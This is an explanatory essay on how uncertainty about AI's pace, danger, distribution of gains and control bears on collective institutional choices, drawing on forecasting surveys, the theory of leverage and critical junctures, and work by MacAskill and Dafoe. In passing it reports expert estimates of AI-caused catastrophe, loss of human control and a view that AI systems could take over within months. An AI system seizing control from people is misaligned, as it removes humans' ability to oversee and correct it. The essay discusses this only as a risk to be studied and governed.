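# How uncertainty about the course of AI affects what collective institutional choices can achieve

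## What is uncertain about AI and which institutional choices are at stake

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, translating documents or reading medical scans. Since the early 2020s, most attention has gone to general-purpose AI systems, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on huge collections of text and other data. People use these systems for almost any task involving language, images or code. The systems have improved quickly, but nobody knows how much further they will improve, what damage they may do, or who will end up richer or more powerful because of them. Governments are writing laws about them anyway, and people disagree about whether this uncertainty gives a society more or less power to steer the outcome.

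An AI trajectory is the path that AI development takes, and at least five things about it are unknown. The first is speed, or how soon systems reach a given level of ability. The second is the ceiling, the level at which improvement stalls, if it ever does. The third is danger, the harm that systems cause through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The fourth is the distribution of gains, meaning which workers, firms and countries profit and which lose. The fifth is control, meaning who decides what the most capable systems do. That could be a handful of companies, one or two governments, a broad public, or no human at all.

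Forecasts of how fast AI will advance may refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, separates three moments: when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when the ability reaches widely used products; and when it affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. American factories needed two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. So a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

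### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters have focused mostly on how fast AI will advance, and usually on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, though each group of forecasters defines the threshold differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier prediction questions. In April and May 2026 it asked whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It used a demanding definition of AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human. *Experts and Superforecasters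 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave such agreement an 80 percent chance. The median forecasts for when it would happen, assuming it does, were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80 percent gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, though medians of separate questions do not strictly multiply.

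Six months later, a much smaller group, the AI Futures Project, gave a much earlier date. Its members, who wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without any AI. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought this was likely to happen in 2027. They changed their forecasts because METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

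These results do not flatly contradict each other, because automating research inside one company is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every desk job at an affordable price. Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The institute did not set that condition, so its panellists could allow for government intervention. These differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of more than twenty years.

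Other forecasts fall between them or far outside. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, put AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in 2020. Its criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is the time firms would need to put the machines to work, but how a question is framed can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

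The same people also keep changing their minds. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. His colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter dates and somewhat more confidence. The jump to 2027 came three months later.

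The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the fast forecasts rely on tidy test problems. He finds that in OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work, AI manages far shorter tasks than those forecasts imply, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. His objection matters for reading any trend based on tests, but it is weaker against METR's November estimate, which concerned the pace of progress at a working company. The institute's panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress at least once. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best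 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific predicted dates as weak ones. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI's arrival, because it has not happened yet, and in a study of 95 older predictions, those by experts were indistinguishable from those by amateurs. Language models drafted most of the RAND review and people checked it, so it is more useful as an overview of the field than as independent evidence.

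### Ceiling, danger, gains and control

Forecasts of how far AI can advance are vaguer. People who expect no limit soon point out that performance has improved predictably with computing power and data over several orders of magnitude. Doubters reply that today's systems lack a working model of the world, and that developers may run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The OECD has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to an acceleration. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD attached no probabilities to these scenarios and found too little evidence to rule any of them out. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probabilities of different levels of AI impact by 2040. On average, they gave 35 percent to a technology of the century, comparable to electricity, 24 percent to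 one of the millennium, comparable to agriculture, and 11 percent to something as large as the rise of humans, leaving 30 percent for anything smaller.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5 and 10 percent if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. No actuarial data support these estimates, but they show that the experts think the danger depends heavily on how fast AI advances, which they disagree about.

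There is even less evidence on who will gain. In a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group described in the RAND review, consultants with an AI model did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. That range keeps changing, so workers can hardly know whether their jobs will fall within it in five years. As for control, the institute's median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if progress is rapid.

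### Four kinds of uncertainty

People who study reform divide this ignorance up differently, according to what it does to a decision.

Aggregate uncertainty means not knowing how a technology or reform will turn out for society as a whole, for example how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

Distributional uncertainty means not knowing which people, firms or countries will gain and which will lose. A junior lawyer may be sure that AI will make legal work cheaper but not know whether her own income will rise or disappear.

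Strategic uncertainty means not knowing what the other parties will do. A company considering holding back a risky model cannot tell whether its rivals would use the delay to overtake it, or whether a government would make them all wait. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts gives a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

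Uncertainty is deep when the parties cannot agree on probabilities or cannot list the possible outcomes. It can concern the total, the shares or the rivals' behaviour. The OECD responds to it with scenarios that have no probabilities attached. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of its size. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own doubt, and about half from disagreement between experts. The most confident quarter put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81 percent or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30 percent or less. AI may already have done so. Inc. Russia reported in late 2026 that an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis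 that passed independent technical checks, although the institute that awards the prize had not yet recognised it.

Aggregate and distributional uncertainty can vary independently. Suppose a country has two equal groups of workers, and everyone knows that AI will add 10 to national income. If a coin toss decides whether group A gains 20 and group B loses 10, or the reverse, only the distribution is uncertain. Now suppose instead that AI will either add 10 or destroy 10, and a law splits the result evenly. Both groups then gain 5 or both lose 5, so only the aggregate is uncertain.

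*AI 2027* predicted the pace of the technology better than it predicted how a rival state would respond. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in August 2026, it judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened as far as the AI Futures Project could tell.

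### The choices

An institution is a lasting rule or body that governs what people, firms and states may do, such as a law, an agency or a treaty. A collective institutional choice is a decision by a group (voters, a legislature, several states, an industry) to create, change or keep an institution. A parliament that reviews an old liability law and leaves it alone has therefore made a collective choice. So has an industry whose members bind themselves to a common testing rule, but not a single firm that delays one of its products.

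With AI, the choices at stake include:

- safety rules on what developers must test, report or withhold, such as the European Union's AI Act;
- liability, meaning who pays when a system does harm, as in the European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers software;
- taxes and social insurance, such as the levy on AI companies' revenue that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, floated in 2025;
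- ownership, as with the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI's business;
- treaties and looser international arrangements, such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance;
- public capacity, meaning the state's own ability to understand and test AI, as at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

Many of these institutional choices are still unsettled. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the international AI summits still run on informal structures, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host sets. In the United States, Amodei was still setting out what AI legislation should contain, in a five-part proposal that thezvi describes in *AI #197*.

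Many reformers hold that society has more room to shape AI while its course is unsettled, because a rule can still change that course. Forecasting lends this view some support. thezvi notes that forecast dates get later if companies or governments act together to slow progress, so a forecast that assumes no slowdown leaves out a decision that a legislature might make. Sarma and colleagues add that predictions affect the events they predict. Moore's law, for instance, began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around.

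The opposing claim is that nobody can reform institutions sensibly without knowing how AI will develop. A legislature that cannot tell whether AI progress will stall or AI will automate AI research next year may choose a rule that is useless in one case and harmful in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, calls this the "evidence dilemma". In Xavier's summary, acting too early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

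Both claims could be true. Uncertainty might raise the leverage of a choice, meaning how much depends on it, while making it harder for the people choosing to tell the better option from the worse. The open question is which effect is larger for each of the four kinds of uncertainty and for each institution.

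## What leverage means and when uncertainty raises it

A choice matters only if the outcome depends on it, and an outcome can be very uncertain without depending on anything people decide. Next month's weather, for example, is uncertain, but legislation can't change it. People who want to act while AI's course is unsettled often reason that their choices matter because the outcome is still open, but that openness alone doesn't show that their choices can affect it.

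Leverage is the difference in expected outcome between the available institutional options. The expected outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose AI will turn out either well, which is worth 100, or badly, which is worth 0. If a certain reform would raise the chance of its turning out well from 20 percent to 80 percent, the expected outcome would rise from 20 to 80, so the leverage is 60.

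### Two equally uncertain worlds

Statisticians measure uncertainty by variance, which is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from the expected one. The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

Var(V) = E[Var(V|A)] + Var(E[V|A])

V is the value of the outcome and A is the choice, in this case whether society reforms. The first term is the average uncertainty that remains after society has chosen. The second is the variation in expected outcome between reforming and not reforming, and it is the only term that comes from the choice.

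In world one, a good outcome has a 50 percent chance with or without reform. If a good outcome scores 100 and a bad one scores 0, the expected score is 50. The actual score is always 50 points away from that, so the variance is 50 squared, or 2,500. All of this variance is in the first term, and leverage is zero.

In world two, a coin toss decides whether reform happens. A good outcome has an 80 percent chance with reform and a 20 percent chance without it. Before the toss, the overall chance is again 50 percent and the variance is 2,500. After the toss, the variance is 1,600 whichever way the coin lands. The two expected outcomes, 80 and 20, are each 30 points from the overall average, so the second term is 30 squared, or 900. The choice therefore explains 36 percent of the variance, and leverage is 60. The variance before the toss is the same in both worlds, so it is not enough to tell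 them apart.

But the share of variance is a poor substitute for leverage. If reform were 99 percent likely, the choice would explain only about 2 percent of the variance, because reform would almost always happen. Abandoning it would still lower the expected outcome by 60. The coin toss also guarantees that nothing else causes both the reform and the good outcome, but real countries that pass AI laws may be richer or better governed than others and might have done better anyway. Applying the formula to their records could therefore easily overstate the effect of the laws.

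Few people can decide alone whether a reform happens. If a reform cannot happen without a campaign, and the campaign has a one in four chance of succeeding, the campaign's expected effect is a quarter of the reform's effect of 60, or 15.

### When more uncertainty helps

Extra uncertainty can still raise leverage, depending on how strongly existing conditions favored one outcome. Suppose a society gets the good outcome if its score is above zero. The score is the sum of a number for existing conditions, one point if the society reforms, and luck, which follows a bell curve.

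Suppose a society's existing conditions are worth minus 3. If luck typically moves the score by only half a point, a bad outcome is almost certain and reform barely changes the odds. If luck typically moves it by 2.5 points, reform raises the chance of a good outcome from about 12 to 21 percent, so leverage is almost 10. If luck typically moves it by 10 points, reform raises the chance only from about 38 to 42 percent, and leverage falls to about 4.

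Now take a society that starts at minus 0.5, close enough that reform alone would carry it over the line. With half a point of luck, reform raises the chance from 16 to 84 percent, a leverage of 68 percentage points. With five points of luck, leverage falls to 8.

Uncertainty helps reformers when they would otherwise almost certainly lose, and even then only up to a point. In a close contest, it mostly makes their efforts matter less to the outcome. People who expect a few companies to end up controlling AI unless something unexpected happens therefore have reason to welcome some unpredictability, but people who think a well-designed law would probably be enough do not.

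### Leverage that nobody can use

In these examples, the people choosing know that reform helps. Suppose instead that reform is equally likely to raise the chance of a good outcome from 20 to 80 percent or to lower it from 80 to 20 percent. One option is better by 60 percentage points, but nobody knows which. Given what people know, both options have a 50 percent chance of a good outcome. Usable leverage, the part of leverage that people can act on given what they know, is therefore zero until they learn something about which option is better.

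On these people's probabilities, the second term of the variance formula is zero, as it is in world one. But here a little evidence would be enough to make reform worthwhile, whereas in world one no discovery could. If people became 60 percent confident that reform helps, its expected effect would be 0.6 × 60 minus 0.4 × 60, or 12.

Doubt about the size of an effect matters much less than doubt about its direction. A voter who thinks world one and world two are equally likely can still expect reform to add 30.

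Every choice has consequences that nobody can foresee, so every choice might seem to be in the hopeless position. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this worry by imagining that someone stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when many other people get home, which changes which children some of them conceive, and those children and their descendants do countless things that other children would not have done. These effects do not fade over time, and nobody can rely on the good ones to cancel out the bad ones. If 10,000 independent effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, their total will typically be about 80 times the size of a single effect, in one direction or the other, and this imbalance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old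 lady will turn out better than walking past.

But people can compare the expected outcomes of two acts without knowing which will actually turn out better. In expectation, unforeseeable effects do cancel. There is no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that walking past her will, so the two possibilities get equal probability and only the foreseeable benefit to her affects the comparison. Similarly, a reform with a foreseeable benefit of 15 keeps its usable leverage of 15 even if its remote consequences are far larger, provided that people have no more reason to expect those consequences to be good than bad.

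This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, a rule that assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence does not favour any of them. The rule gives contradictory answers if people apply it carelessly. If someone knows nothing about the colour of a book, the chance that it is red could be one in two (red or not red) or one in however many colours there are. Greaves thinks the rule is sound enough for cases she calls simple, like that of the old lady, but that in some complex cases it does not apply at all and people really are clueless.

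AI policy seems to contain many complex cases. Requiring a licence to build advanced AI might prevent the release of a dangerous system, but it might also protect the largest companies from competitors and concentrate power in their hands. There are specific and different reasons to expect each effect, so calling the chances equal would be a guess. This is deep uncertainty about direction, and it is worse than the 50–50 example because people cannot even agree that usable leverage is zero. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is more serious than Greaves believes. That dispute matters less for choices about AI laws, since many of them would count as complex even if the distinction holds.

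### Critical junctures

Political scientists call periods of unusually high leverage critical junctures. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome under study. Economic, cultural and organisational constraints normally leave decision-makers little room, but during a juncture these constraints loosen, so powerful people have more plausible options and their decisions have larger consequences.

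"Short" means short compared with the path-dependent process that the juncture starts, in which an early choice makes it harder to change course later. A decade can count as a juncture for something that happens a century later, but not for something that happens the next year. "More likely than usual" means more likely than before or after the juncture. This rules out a slow build-up that finally crosses a threshold, because a decision may not be especially likely to matter at any particular moment in the build-up.

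A critical juncture is always specific to an institution. A country's party system can be wide open to change while its constitution stays fixed, and many institutions survive wars and revolutions intact. So the common claim that AI has reached a critical juncture is incomplete, because it doesn't specify an institution. It could be true of the rules on who pays for damage done by AI and false of military treaties.

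A juncture can also end without change. If people seriously considered a new institution and narrowly rejected it, Capoccia and Kelemen count the episode as a near miss. Researchers who study only successful reforms leave out these cases, and may credit the reforms to conditions that were also present where reform failed. Capoccia's earlier research compared European democracies that collapsed between the world wars with others that survived similar crises.

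To compare junctures, Capoccia and Kelemen use two measures. The probability jump is the rise in the probability of an outcome from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level afterwards, and it counts for more if the outcome ends up close to certain. Temporal leverage is the length of the juncture's effects divided by the length of the juncture itself. They suggest combining the two in a score:

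criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome, and P₁ is the probability after the juncture. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm keeps very old events from getting enormous scores just because of their age. Decisions that raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 get 0.33 on the first part of the score, while decisions that raise it from 0.9 to 0.95 get about 0.05. If the first set came years before the outcome and the second only hours before, the gap in the full score would be even wider. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to show what rival accounts disagree about, and they do not expect historians to calculate such numbers.

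Neither measure is quite leverage in the sense of a difference between options. Temporal leverage is about duration. The probability jump compares the situation before and after a juncture, not the effects of different decisions. If a war raised the chance of a new institution from 0.1 to 0.6 whatever anyone decided, the jump would be large but there would be no leverage. The score does not exclude such a case, although the definition does, so a historian still has to ask what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

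Capoccia and Kelemen try to answer that question in their examples. One is Germany in January 1933, the month leading up to Hitler's appointment as chancellor. They rely on the historian Henry Ashby Turner, who argued that a return to full democracy was no longer possible but a military regime still was, and that the decision lay with about a dozen people. One month of decisions led to a regime that lasted twelve years, 144 times as long.

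Their other example is the European Union, whose treaties gradually came to work almost like a constitution. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. The article brought the Court a steady flow of cases. National judges found the Court a useful ally in domestic disputes, and plaintiffs used European law to challenge national policies. Each group's behaviour encouraged the others', which strengthened European law.

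In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that European law overrode conflicting national law. The later legal system could not have developed without these rulings. But Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that those years were a critical juncture, because the Court always had an interest in extending its own power and plenty of cases in which to do it. If it had not made the rulings then, it might well have made them later. The principles were also not accepted throughout the Community until 1979.

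If they are right, the choice to include Article 177 had far more leverage than the famous rulings, but the treaty's negotiators could use almost none of it because they did not know what they were choosing. This comparison is only suggestive, since it relies on existing histories and a judgement about what the Court would otherwise have done. Still, an obscure clause in an AI law could plausibly matter more than the most debated provisions.

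Other political scientists place much more weight on conditions that existed before a juncture. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a major shock magnifies small differences between countries' institutions and sends them down different paths. In *Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter, Capoccia accepts that earlier conditions limit the options but denies that they always decide which one people take. He cites Thomas Ertman's work on Britain's Reform Act of 1832. People had been demanding parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century, and Ertman argues that it finally came about through the decisions of a few politicians, including Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. This is good evidence that popular demand was not enough by itself, but it doesn't show how likely reform would have been a decade later if those politicians had acted differently.

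### Is the present unusually influential?

Philosophers have asked a similar question on a much larger scale. Derek Parfit believed that humanity is living through the hinge of history, a few dangerous centuries that will decide whether it has a long future. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) considers the bolder claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures a time's influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly, rather than investing them for later.

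This measure depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential. This distinction resembles the one between leverage and usable leverage. The negotiators of Article 177 were in much the same position as the hunter-gatherer.

AI is one of the main reasons people believe the present is special. On one view, whoever controls the first AI that surpasses humans could fix their values in place indefinitely, and nothing before or after would matter as much. MacAskill gives two arguments against believing that we live at such a time.

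The first is about base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million. To get from there to a one-in-ten chance, the evidence would have to be about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. For comparison, a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a ratio of about three. People also tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (Qin did unify China, so Li Si may have been right about the leverage and wrong only about the ranking.)

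The second argument is that influence has been growing along with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, knew nothing of most threats to human survival and had moral views that now seem appalling. That person would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it on improving the distant future, and the same may be true of us and our descendants.

Other considerations suggest that leverage is unusually high today. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a person or a government controls a larger share of everything than it would in a civilisation spread across the stars. Economic growth is also unusually fast and cannot stay that way. Even at 2 percent a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid technological progress makes it more likely that people will discover a technology that determines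 the future, but MacAskill points out that such progress also makes long-term plans less reliable. Uncertainty may therefore increase leverage but also make it harder to use.

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) rejects both of MacAskill's arguments. The base-rate calculation assumes an enormous future for humanity, whereas Parfit thought the present was important because that future was in doubt. If there is a 10 percent chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, that possibility alone gives a randomly chosen person about a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on, which is more than ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion. On the second argument, ignorance may not reduce how much good people could do, only how well they know it. Mogensen also finds the line between direct spending and investment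 unclear, which is a particular problem for institutions. A new agency for testing AI systems does something useful now and also builds the ability to act later, so it could count as either.

Mogensen's correction to the base rate seems right. The ranking also matters more to a philanthropist, who can save money for another century, than to a legislature deciding whether to pass a law. The legislature needs to know how much its present options differ and whether it would lose any of them by waiting. Leverage today could be 60 even if a future century is more influential.

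A framework from MacAskill's later book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is more useful for that decision. It judges the long-term importance of a state of affairs by its significance (how good or bad it is while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it depends on particular actions rather than being likely to happen anyway). Persistence is similar to temporal leverage. Contingency adds the comparison that the probability jump lacks, with what would otherwise have happened. The European Court's rulings were highly significant and persistent, but perhaps not very contingent.

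### Whether competition decides anyway

Technological determinists doubt that societies' use of technology could have gone very differently. Critics mostly use the word "determinism" as an insult, but Dafoe, a political scientist who works at Google DeepMind, defended a version of it in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). In his account, economic and military competition pushes societies along similar paths. A state can refuse a technology that makes its rivals richer or stronger, but it will lose ground to them until it adopts the technology or loses its influence. Over time, the surviving states end up with similar arrangements, whatever they originally wanted.

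If this is right, a country's AI law might work as intended and still have little leverage over the long run. Suppose a law has a leverage of 60 for as long as it lasts, but each year there is a 20 percent chance that competitive pressure forces its repeal. The chance that it survives ten years is about 11 percent, so its expected leverage after ten years is only about 6. This can happen even if politicians are neither foolish nor corrupt, because they face the same pressure every year, much as the European Court faced the same temptation in every case.

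Dafoe argues that determinists can be right under some conditions and constructivists, who think that social groups and their decisions shape technology, under others. The most prominent condition is the scale of analysis. Someone who follows one company for five years will see disputes, accidents and decisions that could have gone the other way, while someone who compares many states over several centuries will see mostly what survived competition.

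Competition also does little to determine which option is chosen when the options cost about the same. Whether people drive on the left or the right makes almost no difference to a country's wealth or power. Economists have used this as an example of a rule that could emerge by accident, as drivers copy one another. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that politicians chose the rule in much of Europe. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across the continent, but military strength did not determine which side was chosen. Some choices about AI may be similar. Two ways of reporting accidents could cost companies the same but differ greatly in what the public learns.

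When a choice does impose a burden, its leverage depends on who has to follow the rule. If a country's main rivals adopted the same AI law and the yearly chance of repeal fell from 20 to 2 percent, the law would have an 82 percent chance of surviving for ten years, and the remaining leverage would be about 49. Determinism is therefore a stronger objection to one country acting alone than to an agreement among all the leading countries, although competition may also prevent them from reaching an agreement.

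Determinism may also discourage people from trying to influence technology. Dotson (2015), a scholar of science and technology, notes that critics have long recognised its antidemocratic slant, and examines how social conditions lead people to believe that some technologies are unavoidable. He applies this to "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not need approval to try something new. A belief can have social causes and still be true, so this does not refute Dafoe. But a legislature convinced that it cannot influence AI will probably not try, and its inaction should not count as evidence that it had no influence. Radio is a better test, since different countries built very different broadcasting systems with the same technology.

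Competition also takes time to erode rules. With a 20 percent yearly chance of repeal, a law still has a 51 percent chance of being in force after three years, and the remaining leverage is about 31. If AI advances slowly, competition has decades to erode the rules, as the determinist expects. If AI systems surpass the best human AI researchers within a few years, decisions with permanent effects might come before the rules have eroded. But the pressure to repeal them would probably also be stronger, because a country would lose more of its lead from a short delay.

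## Whether unsettled times open institutions to change

In most years, legislatures leave most institutions alone, but many political scientists think that institutions become easier to change in unsettled times. If they are right, uncertainty about AI might give reformers an opportunity they would not otherwise have.

The argument has four premises:

1. A shock stops the existing rules from working, or stops them from suiting the people who upheld them.
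2. People no longer know which arrangement would serve them, so they defend the old one less firmly.
3. Somebody has a ready-made idea that explains the trouble and tells people what to build.
4. The new institution outlasts the uncertainty.

All four have to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 24 percent of the time.

### From a shock to a new institution

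The best-known example of a shock in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012) is the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. English landowners tried to hold wages down through the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but they could not enforce it for long, and serfdom declined. In eastern Europe, where lords were somewhat stronger, they tightened their control over the peasants instead. This is good evidence that a shock can undo old rules, but weaker evidence about the effects of uncertainty. The plague changed people's bargaining power more than it confused them about their interests, since both an English labourer and his lord could see in 1352 that the labourer's work had become more valuable.

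The political scientist Mark Blyth gives uncertainty itself a larger role. *Great Transformations* (2002) compares the United States and Sweden in the 1930s, when both countries built institutions to manage their markets, and from the 1970s, when both weakened those institutions. Blyth argues that a deep economic crisis leaves people unsure what to want as well as how to get it. A factory owner in 1932, for example, might have thought higher wages would ruin him or bring him customers. He needed a theory of the slump before he could know which policy was in his interest. In Blyth's account, economic ideas supplied that theory and helped people form coalitions, attack old institutions and design new ones.

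The weak point is the claim that people do not know their own interests. In Blyth's later Swedish case, the employers' federation spent heavily on spreading free-market ideas, and it presumably had a fair idea of what it wanted beforehand. A crisis may confuse some groups much more than others, which would give the less confused groups an advantage.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains where the ready-made ideas come from. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and found that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. Specialists work on proposals for years, often with no prospect of success. Occasionally a crisis or a new administration opens a "policy window", and advocates try to attach their proposal to whatever problem has caught politicians' attention.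 Supporters of urban public transport first presented it as a remedy for congestion, then pollution, then energy shortages. The window usually closes soon, because attention moves on or because nobody has a workable proposal.

But a policy window can open without much uncertainty, for example because a law is due for renewal or one side has won decisively. In a review of the field, *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change*, Hogan (2019) describes research by Garrett and Lange on the Thatcher government's trade union laws in the early 1980s. Garrett and Lange argue that a landslide creates an opening by giving the winner an overwhelming mandate. In that case, reform became easier because it was clear who held power.

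The evidence for persistence is mostly historical and may be biased, because anyone who traces a lasting institution back to its origin will find a beginning that seems decisive. Capoccia and Kelemen's near misses are meant to correct this bias.

### Measuring uncertainty about institutions

*Experiments About Institutions* (Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman, 2024) tries to avoid this problem by defining critical junctures as moments of deep uncertainty about future institutions, whether or not change follows. The definition includes the revolutions of 1848, which the historian G. M. Trevelyan called "the turning point at which modern history failed to turn". It also includes Prague in 1968, Beijing in 1989 and Cairo in 2011, where the old order survived or soon returned, and Leipzig in 1989, where the old order fell.

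If several outcomes are possible during a juncture, people living through it should be unsure what rules will govern them. They should give some weight to each outcome and disagree with one another about which is likely. Researchers can observe this uncertainty and disagreement while the juncture is under way, so in principle they can identify an opening for change whether or not reform succeeds.

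In *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026) applied the definition to old newspaper articles. They trained a classifier based on a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to detect uncertainty about institutions. They ran it on 11.95 million articles that *The Times* of London published between 1800 and 2019, and focused their analysis on the years from 1900. The resulting index rises when reporting contains more uncertainty about the rules of power.

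Callen and colleagues had another reason for studying beliefs as events unfolded. Economists have often looked for accidental causes of institutional change, such as a plague or a disease environment, because these make it easier to separate cause from effect. But people may behave differently when they see a change coming, so a record of what they expected would be useful. Callen and colleagues give an example, which they acknowledge is speculative, of English landowners on the eve of the commercial revolution. If a new source of silver suddenly enriched the merchants, the landowners might fight back. If they watched trade grow for decades, some might send their sons to study law or learn banking, and later accept a compromise.

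For 1900 to 2019, the index shows high uncertainty in some periods when no formal institution changed, as the definition implies it should. Before the First World War, it also rose earlier than established measures of risk. But researchers have to be careful when they use a modern language model to look for early warnings, because it has usually been trained on text written after the war, which could affect how it classifies an article from 1913.

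Most other indices measure different kinds of uncertainty or risk. The Economic Policy Uncertainty Index uses newspaper mentions of the economy, policy and uncertainty. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) also uses a language model, to score about 5 million articles from three American newspapers between 1960 and 2025, but it measures geopolitical risk. The threat of war can be severe while nobody doubts how a country will choose its next government, as in the United States during the Cuban missile crisis. A country can also face a constitutional crisis with no foreign enemy involved.

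Callen and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that institutional uncertainty in the United States and the United Kingdom "today" is as high as in the early 1940s, and that other leading measures miss this. But their newspaper archive ends in 2019, before the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Brexit and Donald Trump's first presidency may have contributed to the high reading, but today's AI systems could not have.

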